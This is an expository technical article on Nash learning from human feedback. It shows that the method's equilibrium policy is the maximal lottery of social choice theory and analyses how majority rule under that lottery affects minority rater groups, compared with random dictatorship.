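# Majority Rule in Nash Preference Optimization: Maximal Lotteries and Minority Rater Groups

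## From raters' comparisons to a trained policy

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgments about which of two responses is better. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proposed it as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of steering a chatbot towards what people want. Both methods start from the same kind of data, and both normally produce a single model for everyone. Because people disagree, each method has to combine many opinions into one result, so each is in effect a voting rule. NLHF uses a rule that social choice theorists, who study how groups can reach decisions from conflicting preferences, have known since the 1960s and call the maximal lottery.

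### What raters do, and what pooling removes

A rater (developers also say annotator or labeler) reads a prompt and two responses, and picks the better response. Some projects ask for a ranking of several responses and split it into pairs. The meaning of "better" depends on the instructions. Developers often give raters an outside rubric, but under the instructions reproduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), raters were to judge by their own preferences, values and interests. When two raters disagree while applying the same rubric, at least one has probably made a mistake, whereas two raters who disagree while reporting their own values may both have followed the instructions correctly.

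Developers then pool the answers to estimate the preference probability P(a ≻ b) for each pair of responses a and b. This is the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers a to b. If 60 out of 100 raters choose a, the estimate is 0.6. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that most of the training methods they survey, including RLHF and NLHF, take only these probabilities as input.

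By this stage nobody can tell which rater made which choice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices reveal the overall balance of opinion on a pair of responses but not the kind of disagreement that produced it. An even split, for example, could come from identical people who all waver between the two responses, from two equal camps that would never change their minds, or from people who have no preference and pick at random because the form does not let them abstain.

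Asking raters the same question twice would distinguish a divided population from a wavering one. In the divided population, a rater always repeats the first answer, while two different raters disagree half the time. In the wavering population, a rater disagrees with their own earlier answer as often as with another rater's. But few public datasets keep the information needed for this test. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of disagreement between pools of raters, reports that HelpSteer2 provides aggregated scores without rater identities, and that in PRISM no two people rate the same item.

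Suppose P(a ≻ b) is 0.6. The raters may include a minority rater group, meaning raters who share preferences or a background and supply less than half of the comparisons. In this example, the group would be the 40 percent who consistently prefer b. Or there may be no minority, and the raters may be similar people who each choose a over b 60 percent of the time. A method whose only input is P must produce the same model for both populations.

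### Margins, winners and cycles

The majority margin of a over b is the share of raters who prefer a minus the share who prefer b:

M(a, b) = P(a ≻ b) − P(b ≻ a)

If raters always have to choose, the margin M(a, b) equals 2P(a ≻ b) − 1, so a 60–40 split gives a margin of 0.2. The margins for all pairs form a square table, the margin matrix M. Its diagonal is zero, and M(b, a) is always −M(a, b), because b trails a by the same amount that a leads b.

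Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, illustrate this with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats red by three votes to two, a margin of 0.2, and beats green by the same margin. Red beats green unanimously, a margin of 1. Blue is therefore the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Here the same three people form the majority both times, but a response can be a Condorcet winner with a different majority in each contest.

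There may also be no Condorcet winner. In another of their examples, Ana ranks the colours red, blue, green. Bob ranks them green, red, blue, and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Ana and Bob prefer red to blue. Ana and Carla prefer blue to green. Bob and Carla prefer green to red. Each person's ranking is perfectly consistent, and yet the majorities go round in a circle, which is called a Condorcet cycle. Every vote ends two to one, so every margin is one third in one direction or the other:

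| Margin of row over column | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | +1/3 | −1/3 |
| Blue | −1/3 | 0 | +1/3 |
| Green | +1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

### The maximal lottery

Whichever colour a committee picked for Ana, Bob and Carla, two of the three would have preferred some other colour. One solution is to assign each option a probability instead of picking a single winner. Social choice theorists call such a distribution a lottery. We can compare two lotteries p and q much as we compare two options in a vote. We draw one option from each, look up the margin of p's option over q's, and average over all possible draws. In matrix notation, this average is pᵀMq, the expected majority margin of p over q.

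A maximal lottery is a distribution p for which pᵀMq is at least zero whatever q is. In other words, no other distribution beats it in an average pairwise vote. It is also the solution of

max over p, min over q, of pᵀMq

which describes a game. One player chooses p, an opponent chooses q, and the opponent pays the first player the expected margin.

Such a distribution always exists, even when a Condorcet winner does not. Brandt (2022), in *Stochastic Choice and Dynamics based on Pairwise Comparisons*, gives a short argument. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, the most that the first player can guarantee equals the least that the opponent can limit that player to. The game is symmetric, because swapping the players only reverses the sign of every margin. The guaranteed amount must therefore equal its own negative, so it is zero. This means some p guarantees at least zero against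 anything the opponent plays, and that p is a maximal lottery. It is nearly always the only one. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, note that there is exactly one whenever the number of voters is odd and every voter has a strict ranking.

The three-way cycle is small enough to solve by hand. Let r, b and g be the probabilities the lottery gives to red, blue and green. Checking the lottery against each single colour is enough, because its margin against any mixture is a weighted average of its margins against the three colours.

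- Against red, blue loses by a third and green wins by a third, so the expected margin is (g − b)/3.
- Against blue, red wins and green loses, which gives (r − g)/3.
- Against green, blue wins and red loses, which gives (b − r)/3.

None of these may be negative, so g is at least b, b is at least r, and r is at least g. This is possible only if all three are equal, so each colour gets a probability of one third.

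*Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) contains a variation on these numbers. If only two options are available and two out of three voters prefer the first, the maximal lottery gives the first option probability 1 and the second probability 0. Adding a third option that completes a cycle like the one above raises the second option's probability to one third, although no voter has changed their mind about the original pair. A losing response's probability therefore depends on which other responses are available, as well as on how many people like it.

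### Two training routes

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. Researchers call a model in this role a policy, written π. Training on comparisons shifts those probabilities.

RLHF does this in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, which gives each response a score r(a). To connect scores with comparisons they normally use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

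P(a ≻ b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If two responses have equal scores, raters should be equally likely to prefer either one. With a lead of one point, about 73 percent of raters should prefer the higher-scoring response, and with a lead of two points, about 88 percent. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In the second stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to produce high-scoring responses more often, while a KL penalty, which lowers the training reward as the policy moves away from a reference policy, keeps it near its starting point. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the scores rank responses by their Borda score, the chance that a response beats a randomly drawn alternative.

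Single scores for each response cannot represent a cycle, because red would have to score higher than blue, blue higher than green, and green higher than red. For Ana, Bob and Carla, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three colours the same score, so it predicts an even split on each pair, although the votes went two to one.

NLHF drops the scores. In the pipeline that Munos and colleagues describe, developers train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses together and returns an estimate of P(a ≻ b). Nothing forces those estimates to line up on one scale, so the model can represent a cycle. The comparison then extends from responses to policies: P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a rater prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. The aim is to find

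π* = arg max over π, min over π′, of P(π ≻ π′)

that is, the policy whose worst result against any rival is as good as possible. This too is a game, now between two policies whose payoffs always add up to 1. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Since the game is symmetric, both players can use the same policy in equilibrium, and a policy that faces its own copy wins exactly half the time. No rival can then do better than half against it. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, accordingly describe this kind of alignment as "non-domination", in contrast to maximizing some hidden utility. They also separate it from earlier methods that trained a policy to win against one fixed opponent, since success there is no protection against a stronger rival.

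The second policy is used only in training. In the main algorithm of Munos and colleagues, the current model writes one response, and a blend of the current model and the initial model writes another. The preference model estimates the chance that a rater would prefer the first, and that estimate is the reward for the next update. Many variants have followed, including SPO, SPPO, INPO and COMAL. Cai and colleagues explain that an important difference among them is whether the final model approaches the equilibrium or only the average of all the models produced during training does.

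### Why the two games are the same

For a single prompt, and without the KL penalty, the equilibrium policy of NLHF is the maximal lottery. This takes only a line or two to show. If raters always choose, then P(a ≻ b) = ½ + ½M(a, b). Averaging over a response drawn from π and one drawn from π′ gives

P(π ≻ π′) = ½ + ½πᵀMπ′

Halving a payoff and adding a constant does not change which strategy is best. A policy that maximizes its worst-case win rate therefore also maximizes its worst-case expected margin, and a guaranteed win rate of one half is equivalent to a guaranteed margin of zero.

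Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove a slightly more general version that allows for indifference, counting each tie as half a vote for each side. Ordinary comparison data already work this way if indifferent raters pick at random. If they tend to pick the first response instead, the data will be biased, so the paper recommends shuffling the order.

The identity depends on some idealizations. The set of responses must be finite, which a cap on length ensures. The preference model must be accurate, and the policy must be able to take any distribution. With many prompts, such a policy can have a separate distribution for each one, so the overall game splits into one game per prompt. Losing the vote on one prompt therefore gives a minority rater group no extra weight on the next.

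Maura-Rivero and colleagues also tested the cyclic case on a small language model. They generated 2,048 artificial comparisons from a population with cyclic preferences over three colours and trained copies of Gemma 2, a model with two billion parameters, to name a favourite colour. The copy trained with SPO named each colour about a third of the time, as the theory predicts. The copy trained with RLHF named only green. The experiment used three one-word answers and no KL penalty, which is close to the ideal conditions of the proof. It confirms that the mathematics can carry over to a trained network, but it provides little evidence about long answers to open questions.

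### Where the idea came from

The French mathematician Germain Kreweras first proposed choosing a lottery this way in 1965. His version used only the winner of each pairwise vote, not the margin. Peter Fishburn studied the idea in more depth in 1984 and, according to Brandt, introduced the term "maximal lottery". Others kept rediscovering it, including Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015). They were working on systems that learn from pairwise feedback, such as a search engine that mixes two rankings and records which results people click. They wanted a definition of "best" that would still work when preferences form cycles, and they called theirs the "von Neumann winner", after von Neumann's minimax theorem, which guarantees that it exists. Munos and colleagues first circulated their work on language models in December 2023, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues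 followed in January 2025 with the proof that connects NLHF to maximal lotteries.

Brandl and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the rule is the only one with two kinds of consistency. First, if two separate electorates would each accept the same lottery, their union accepts it too. Second, adding variants of one option does not change the probabilities of the other options. This second property is attractive for language models, which can phrase the same answer in many ways.

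These properties describe the result for the electorate as a whole, as does the guarantee of winning at least half of all comparisons on average. That average can hide large differences between raters. The margin matrix doesn't show whether the same raters lose every vote or different raters lose each time. If the same raters always lose, and they share a settled view of what a good response is, what do they get from the trained model?

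## Why a bare majority receives all the probability

A response preferred by a minority of raters may get no probability. When one response wins every head-to-head vote, the maximal lottery gives it a probability of 1, whether it leads by two percentage points or ninety-eight.

### The proof

The winning response c is a strict Condorcet winner, so its majority margin M(c, x) is positive for every other response x. A policy that always produces c is a maximal lottery because its expected margin against any opponent distribution is a weighted average of c's margins over the opponent's responses, none of which is negative.

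No other distribution qualifies. Take any p that gives c less than the full probability, and let it face an opponent that always plays c. When p produces c, the two sides tie. When p produces some other response x, it loses by M(c, x). Its expected margin is therefore

−Σ p(x) M(c, x), summed over every x other than c

which is less than zero. A maximal lottery cannot lose to anything, so p is not one.

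The size of the loss doesn't matter in this argument. Suppose c leads its only rival by 51 to 49, and a policy produces the rival 10 percent of the time and c otherwise. That policy wins 49.9 percent of comparisons against one that always produces c. The equilibrium condition requires at least half, so it rules out this policy just as it rules out one that loses every comparison.

Conversely, if no two responses tie exactly, a policy that always gives the same response can be an equilibrium only if that response beats all the others. Otherwise, an opponent would play a response that beats it. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves both directions for NLHF.

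Rewarding the log-odds of winning instead of the probability doesn't soften the result. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) examines games whose payoff is a function Ψ of the preference probability. The proof above still works if the payoff for any probability above one half is at least the payoff for an even split, and the payoff for any probability below one half is strictly lower. Every strictly increasing function meets that condition.

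### Two responses

With only two responses, a and b, one of them is a Condorcet winner unless the vote is exactly tied. If 51 percent of raters prefer a, the policy is (1, 0), which always produces a. If that share drops to 49 percent, the policy becomes (0, 1), which always produces b. At exactly 50 percent, every distribution over a and b is a maximal lottery.

Random dictatorship, by contrast, picks one voter at random and returns that voter's favourite, so each response gets a probability equal to the share of voters who rank it first.

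| Share of raters who prefer a | Probability of a, maximal lottery | Probability of a, random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0 | 0.49 |
| 50% | anything from 0 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 51% | 1 | 0.51 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.70 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.99 |

The maximal lottery is a step function of group size. A minority's preferred response gets zero probability whether the minority is 49 percent or 1 percent of raters, so no one can tell from the policy how large the minority was.

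*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a near-tie of this sort to criticize both training methods, since RLHF without a KL penalty makes the same jump. Maura-Rivero and colleagues found a similar result in experiments with a simulated population that preferred blue to red by 60 to 40. When those were the only two options, the RLHF and SPO copies of Gemma 2 both named blue almost every time. The choice between the two methods matters to a minority only when there are at least three possible responses.

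Kim and colleagues also object that the step makes the policy fragile. Suppose 51 percent of a large population prefers a, and a developer asks 1,000 randomly chosen people. About a quarter of such samples will have a majority for b, and training on one of them would reverse the policy completely. Under random dictatorship, the same sampling error would move the probabilities by a point or two.

*A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2021) describes an urn process that gives some intuition for why a bare majority receives all the probability. Each ball in the urn is labelled with an option. A random voter draws two balls, picks the option they prefer, relabels the losing ball with the winner's name and puts both back. Occasionally a random ball gets a random label, so that no option disappears for good. If the urn is large and random relabelling is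 rare, the winners' long-run frequencies come close to a maximal lottery.

If 51 percent of the voters prefer a to b, then whenever one ball of each kind comes out, a gains a ball with probability 0.51 and loses one with probability 0.49. The urn therefore drifts towards a, whatever its current mix, until nearly every ball is labelled a. The size of the majority affects only how fast this happens, so a 90–10 split would give the same result much sooner.

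For two options, the step maximizes the average chance that a voter gets what they want, as Brandt (2017) points out in *Rolling the Dice*. If two out of three voters prefer *a*, always choosing *a* gives voters an average chance of 2/3. Under random dictatorship the average is 5/9, because two voters have a chance of 2/3 and the third has a chance of 1/3.

If a share s of raters prefers the more popular response, a rater's average chance of getting their preferred response is s under the step and s² + (1 − s)² under random dictatorship. At a 51 to 49 split, these averages are 51 percent and 50.02 percent. This close to a tie, moving from random dictatorship to the step raises the average chance by about one percentage point but lowers the chance for raters who prefer b from 49 percent to zero.

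### Who makes up the majority

A Condorcet winner can win its pairwise votes with the same supporters each time or with different ones, and these two cases affect minorities very differently.

If more than half the raters rank a response first, their votes alone are enough for it to win against every alternative. The other raters' rankings don't affect this result, even if they all consider the response the worst available. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a model with SPO on comparisons from the five-person colour example, it named blue with a probability close to 1, although blue was the least favourite colour of the two-fifths who wanted red.

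Now suppose that no response has a majority of first choices:

- 40 percent of raters rank A first, then C, then B.
- 40 percent rank B first, then C, then A.
- 20 percent rank C first.

C beats A by 60 to 40 with the votes of the B and C supporters, and beats B by the same margin with the votes of the A and C supporters. C is the Condorcet winner and receives all the probability, although it is the favourite of the smallest group.

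For instance, A and B might be essays on opposite sides of a political dispute, and C one that sets out both positions. Most raters would then get their second choice, and no partisan would see the essay they like least. Random dictatorship would produce A 40 percent of the time, B 40 percent and C 20 percent, so each partisan would have a 40 percent chance of seeing that essay.

Whether the partisans are better off with C depends on how much they like it. Suppose an A supporter values A at 1, B at 0 and C at u, between 0 and 1. The maximal lottery gives this rater u, while random dictatorship gives 0.4 + 0.2u on average, so the maximal lottery is better for them if u is above one half and worse if it is below. Comparisons record only that C falls between A and B, so two populations with identical votes could be better off under different rules.

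A response can even receive all the probability without being anyone's first choice. If three equal groups of raters have different first choices but the same second choice, that second choice beats each favourite by two to one and gets a probability of 1. Random dictatorship gives it a probability of 0, and critics of that rule often cite this failure to compromise.

The maximal lottery selects a compromise when neither camp has a majority, but once one camp does, that camp's favourite beats every other response. Suppose the raters who put C first are removed, and 51 percent of the rest rank the essays A, C, B while 49 percent rank them B, C, A. A now beats both B and C by 51 to 49, so the policy always produces A. It never produces C, even though nobody ranks C last, and almost half the raters always get the essay they like least.

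### Why variants force majority rule

Brandl and colleagues note that infinitely many reasonable rules exist for two options. The natural extremes are giving all the probability to the majority's option, even if only 51 percent prefer it, and giving each option probability in proportion to its support. Their theorem on maximal lotteries does not assume the first rule but derives it from conditions about merging electorates and adding similar options.

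The merger property is formally called population-consistency. Cloning-consistency means that adding variants of one option doesn't change the probabilities of the others. Options count as variants if every voter ranks them next to each other. The theorem uses a stronger form of cloning-consistency, composition-consistency, which also requires the rule to divide the variants' combined probability among them as it would if they were the only options.

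The requirement about division rules out every proportional compromise between two responses. Suppose 60 percent of voters prefer a to b, and some rule assigns probability λ to a. Add a third response c, so that the 60 percent rank a, b, c and the other 40 percent rank c, b, a.

- Every voter ranks a and b next to each other. As a pair they lead c by 60 to 40, so together they get λ. Inside the pair a leads b by 60 to 40, so a takes a fraction λ of that share and ends up with λ².
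- Every voter also ranks b and c next to each other. Against that pair a leads by 60 to 40, so a gets λ.

Both calculations describe the same election, so λ² must equal λ, which is true only of 0 and 1. Population-consistency then settles which. Response a is the right choice for a unanimous electorate that prefers it, and an acceptable choice for an evenly split one. Any electorate with a majority for a is a mixture of those two, so a must be acceptable there too, and λ is 1. (The argument takes for granted that the rule ignores the names of the options, which Brandl and colleagues derive from composition-consistency.)

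Random dictatorship fails at this point. In the same election it gives 0.6 to a, nothing to b and 0.4 to c. Together, a and b get the correct total of 0.6, but a consistent division would give 0.36 to a and 0.24 to b. Any rule that gives a 40 percent minority some definite share of a two-way vote will run into the same contradiction, however the rest of the rule is designed.

The full theorem singles out maximal lotteries for any number of options. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, extend it to electorates with a finite number of voters and show that it needs an unlimited supply of alternatives. If the supply is finite, other rules can also satisfy both conditions, but their results must still be approximately maximal. A language model with a cap on response length can produce only finitely many responses, so the theorem is a very good approximation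 for it but not exact.

The conditions have some practical appeal because they prevent an organizer from changing the result by splitting up the electorate or adding near-copies of an option. However, the protection against near-copies covers only variants that every rater ranks side by side. If some raters care more about tone than content, they may rank two paraphrases of an answer far apart, and the condition no longer applies.

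In another version of the theorem, maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies population-consistency, cloning-consistency and Condorcet-consistency, which requires that a Condorcet winner get a probability of 1. Random dictatorship satisfies the first two conditions but not the third. This version gives someone who doubts majority rule little reason to change their mind, because Condorcet-consistency is the point in dispute. The version with composition-consistency is a stronger argument for majority rule, because none of its premises refers to majorities.

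AI researchers became interested in the combination through the problem of ranking AI systems. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) treated each test task as a voter and compared nine voting rules. Only maximal lotteries had all three of Condorcet-, clone- and population-consistency. The comparison did not include random dictatorship. Its voters were also tasks, which have no stake in the outcome, so its case for maximal lotteries does not apply directly to people with conflicting values.

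### The Arrow-style result

A separate argument starts from a 1951 theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow about methods that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. Pareto optimality requires that a unanimous preference carry over to the group. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the group's comparison of two options depend only on how individuals compare those two. Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, in which one fixed person always decides, satisfies both conditions.

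Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, avoid this conclusion by letting the group choose lotteries as well as single options and by allowing collective preferences to be cyclic. With at least five options, exactly one rule then satisfies Arrow's two conditions and treats voters equally. Under this rule, the group prefers lottery p to lottery q when p has a positive expected majority margin over q, and its most preferred lottery is the maximal lottery.

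Independence in this theorem means that adding a third response cannot change which of a and b the group prefers, though it can change how often the policy produces b, as happens when the new response completes a cycle.

The drawback of the theorem is that the rule must ignore how strongly people feel. An example from the same paper shows why. One voter assigns values of 1, 0 and 0 to options a, b and c, and another assigns 1/3, 1 and 0. Adding up the values puts a ahead of b, by 4/3 to 1. If the first voter's value for b rises from 0 to 1/2, b's total becomes 3/2 and b overtakes a, although both voters still rank a and b as they did before. This reversal violates Arrow's independence condition.

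In the theorem, each person compares two lotteries by which is more likely to give the better result, not by how strongly they prefer one result to another. Someone who ranks A, B, C must then prefer a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of C to getting B for certain, even if C would be a disaster for them. Brandl and Brandt prove that Arrow's conditions and equal treatment allow no other kind of preference once voters may rank the options freely, and they cite experiments in which people do choose this way.

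A group that finds a response mildly annoying has the same influence as an equally large group that finds it deeply harmful. For minority raters, this is the most important limitation of the result. Anyone who thinks strength of feeling should count has to reject independence of irrelevant alternatives, and with it the theorem's support for maximal lotteries.

### What random dictatorship keeps and gives up

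In 1977 the philosopher Allan Gibbard characterized the rules under which no voter can gain by misreporting their preferences. Brandt explains that this result implies that, when voters have strict rankings, random dictatorship is the only such rule that also treats voters equally and never selects an option that everyone considers worse than some other option. Maximal lotteries meet the last two requirements, so a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting under them.

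| Property | Maximal lottery | Random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| A Condorcet winner gets probability 1 | Yes | No |
| A result shared by two electorates survives a merger | Yes | Yes |
| Adding variants leaves other options' probabilities unchanged | Yes | Yes |
| Variants divide their share as they would on their own | Yes | No |
| No voter can gain by misreporting | No | Yes |
| Every voter's favourite gets some probability | No | Yes |
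| Preference probabilities are enough to compute it | Yes | No |

The last row matters most for training. Suppose half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pairwise vote is a tie, and random dictatorship splits the probability between A and C. In another population, half the raters rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Every pairwise vote is also a tie, but random dictatorship splits the probability between B and C. Both populations have the same preference probabilities, so they cannot be distinguished from those probabilities alone.

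Kim and colleagues conclude that no method limited to such data can implement random dictatorship, so the proportional rules built for training either approximate it or use more information about each rater.

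## What minorities receive when no response beats all others

A Condorcet winner gets all the probability, so raters who favour another response may see it only if there is no winner. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, by Kaizhao Liu, Qi Long and colleagues, argues that there is usually no winner. Liu and colleagues conclude that NLHF can preserve minority preferences even without a KL penalty, whereas a fully optimized reward-based policy collapses to one response whether or not there is a winner.

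If no response beats all others and no head-to-head vote ties, the equilibrium mixes at least three responses. A mixture of only two would lose to an opponent that always played whichever of the two the majority prefers.

A Condorcet cycle does not always produce a mixture. In one of the paper's examples, three responses beat each other in a circle, but a fourth beats each of them with between 51 and 53 percent of the vote, so it gets all the probability. The effect on minorities therefore depends on how often one response beats all others rather than on how often cycles occur.

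### Why a winner might be rare

Estimating that chance requires an assumption about how raters' rankings are distributed. The simplest assumption, called impartial culture, is that each rater independently has an equal probability of holding any of the n! possible rankings of the n responses.

The Luce model is more flexible. It gives each response a positive weight, and a rater builds a ranking from the top down. At each step, the chance of picking a response is its weight divided by the total weight of the responses still left. If all the weights are equal, the model reduces to impartial culture. Liu and colleagues' theorem requires the weights to stay between two fixed positive numbers, so no response can be arbitrarily better than the rest.

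Under these conditions, with m raters and n responses, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists shrinks in proportion to

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

apart from logarithmic factors. Here ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up.

| Number of raters | Chance of a winner shrinks like |
|---|---|
| 3 | n^(−1/2) |
| 5 | n^(−2/3) |
| 101 | n^(−50/51) |
| Any even number from 4 | n^(−1) |

Sauermann (2022, *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*) had already found exactly how fast the chance that one response beats all others falls as the number of responses, n, grows, under impartial culture with an odd number of raters. For three raters, the chance is roughly 2.8/√n, which is about 28 percent with 100 responses and 3 percent with 10,000.

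A rough calculation for impartial culture explains the exponent. A response is a Condorcet winner only if, for each rival, more than half of the raters rank the response above that rival.

- Suppose the response is a fraction u of the way down every rater's list. A given rival is above it on ⌈m/2⌉ particular lists with probability u^⌈m/2⌉.
- There are about n rivals, so the response is likely to survive only if u^⌈m/2⌉ is no more than about 1/n. This means u can be at most about n^(−1/⌈m/2⌉).
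- The chance that one response is that close to the top of all m lists is u^m, or n^(−m/⌈m/2⌉).
- Any of the n responses could be the one that manages it, so the total chance is n times as large.

With three raters and 10,000 responses, a winner typically has to be in about the top 1 percent of all three lists.

Liu and colleagues prove that if more than half of the raters follow the model, the chance of a winner still tends to zero as the number of responses grows, whatever rankings the other raters have.

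### Few raters or many

The theorem fixes the number of raters and lets the number of responses go to infinity. Liu and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a developer has finitely many raters, while a language model can generate practically unlimited responses. However, under the same Luce model, fixing the number of responses and adding raters gives the opposite result.

In the Luce model, a randomly drawn rater prefers response i to response j with probability equal to i's weight divided by the sum of their weights. This is a Bradley–Terry model in which each score is the logarithm of a weight. If one response has the largest weight, it beats every other response in the population as a whole. Liu and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry preferences without ties always have such a response, called a Condorcet winner. There is no Condorcet winner in their main theorem because a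 handful of raters is a poor sample of the population.

Suppose one response has a weight of 2 and all the others have a weight of 1. A rater then prefers it to any given rival with probability 2/3. With three raters, a given rival has a 26 percent chance of beating it, so among hundreds of rivals some almost certainly will. With 1,001 raters and a million rivals, the chance that any rival beats it is less than one in a quadrillion, and NLHF would give that response all the probability. The paper's simulations used three to six raters and 100 to 400 responses.

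The Luce model also has no minority rater groups, because all raters draw their rankings from the same distribution. When three such raters produce a mixed policy, the mixture reflects which three people the developer happened to ask.

Other models of a leaning population behave the same way. In the Mallows model, a rater's ranking is less likely the more swaps of neighbouring responses separate it from a shared reference ranking. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, note that the probability that the top response in the reference ranking is the Condorcet winner tends to 1 as raters are added.

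Under impartial culture, by contrast, every pair of responses is exactly tied in the population, so adding raters never reveals a population majority. Kim and Shin (2026) prove in *Kelly's conjectures on Condorcet winner probabilities for odd electorates* that adding one response or two raters always makes a winner less likely, provided there are at least three responses and an odd number of raters, at least three. Pittel (2025) shows in *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner* that the probability of a winner still goes to zero as the numbers of responses and raters both grow, provided the number of raters is much larger than the fourth power of the number of responses.

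Yet even with exact ties in the population, a winner is common when there are few responses. With three responses and a very large number of raters, impartial culture produces a winner about 91 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues instead chose at random the share of raters who hold each of the six possible rankings of three responses. About 94 percent of the resulting populations had a winner, and the rest had a cycle.

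Sauermann shows that a winner is even less likely under some other distributions than under impartial culture. For example, a large population split equally between the rankings of Ana, Bob and Carla has no winner.

In a large pool of raters with stable factions, whether one response beats all others depends mostly on the factions' sizes and preferences, and little on chance. If more than half the raters have the same favourite, that response wins, however many alternatives the model could generate.

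The theorem is more relevant to a pool of three factions, each smaller than half and each sharing one ranking. Any two factions then form a majority, so the pool has the same winners and losers as three individual raters. If the three rankings were independent, the n^(−1/2) rate would apply, and a winner would be rare when there are many responses.

This is probably the best case for Liu and colleagues' argument, but it is hard to believe that the rankings would be unrelated. Political opponents can usually agree that a clear answer is better than a garbled one. Many of the n responses are also likely to be near-copies. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model's output tends to concentrate around a few kinds of answer, each worded in many ways. A thousand responses might contain only three or four answers that people would rank differently because of their substance.

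Liu and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap, noting that raters usually rank only a few responses and that developers stop training before the policy reaches its optimum.

### Mixing different versions of the majority's answer

A policy can mix several versions of the same answer without giving any probability to the answer a minority supports. Suppose a1, a2 and a3 are versions of an answer that 60 percent of raters support, and b is the answer that the other 40 percent support.

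| Share of raters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 20% | a1, a2, a3, b |
| 20% | a2, a3, a1, b |
| 20% | a3, a1, a2, b |
| 20% | b, a1, a2, a3 |
| 20% | b, a3, a2, a1 |

The minority splits evenly on every pair of the majority's versions, so the majority decides those votes. Version a1 beats a2, a2 beats a3, and a3 beats a1, each by 60 to 40. All three also beat b by 60 to 40. There is no Condorcet winner, and the maximal lottery gives a1, a2 and a3 probability one third each and b probability zero. Against any of the three versions, this lottery wins, loses and ties equally often. Against b, its expected margin is 0.2.

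The policy mixes more than one response but never produces b, so the 40 percent of raters whose favourite is b always get an answer they like less. Each of the other responses is the favourite of only 20 percent. Random dictatorship would produce b with probability 0.4.

The minority would do better if its members agreed on a second choice. If they all ranked the responses b, a1, a2, a3, then a1 would beat b, and it would also beat a2 by 80 to 20 and a3 by 60 to 40. As the Condorcet winner, a1 would get all the probability. The minority would have more influence in this case, where the policy always gives a1, than it had when the policy mixed three responses.

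The Smith set is the smallest non-empty group of responses that each beat every response outside the group. If there is a Condorcet winner, the set contains only that response. In this example, it consists of a1, a2 and a3. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, an NLHF equilibrium never gives any probability to a response outside the Smith set, so b receives none.

To prove that an equilibrium policy only produces responses in the Smith set, let s be a maximal lottery for the contest among the set's members alone. Its expected margin is non-negative against each member and positive against every response outside the set, because every member beats every outside response. Any policy that sometimes produces an outside response therefore loses to s on average, so it cannot be an equilibrium.

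If all the other raters rank a minority's favourite response last, that response loses every pairwise vote. It is therefore outside the Smith set and gets no probability, even if the majority raters disagree with each other about everything else. A minority's response can get probability only if other raters help it win some pairwise votes.

Even membership of the Smith set is no guarantee. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses, y1 to y4, in which every vote splits two to one:

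- y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3, and y3 beats y1.
- y4 beats y1 but loses to y2 and y3.

All four responses are in the Smith set, but the only equilibrium gives y1, y2 and y3 a probability of one third each and y4 zero. Against that mixture, y4 wins a third of the votes. Liu and colleagues say that equilibria can leave out some preferences in this way, and they call for refined methods that would avoid this.

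### Shares that do not match group sizes

Sometimes every group's favourite does get some probability. But the amounts can be surprising. Suppose there are three groups:

| Share of raters | Ranking | Chance of first choice | Chance of second choice | Chance of last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A, B, C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 35% | B, C, A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 25% | C, A, B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

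The probabilities come from the pairwise votes. A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40, so the margins are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three responses. The lottery's expected margin is

- 0.2c − 0.3b against A,
- 0.3a − 0.5c against B,
- 0.5b − 0.2a against C.

None of these three margins can be negative, which is possible only when all three are zero. A then has a probability of 0.5, B 0.2 and C 0.3.

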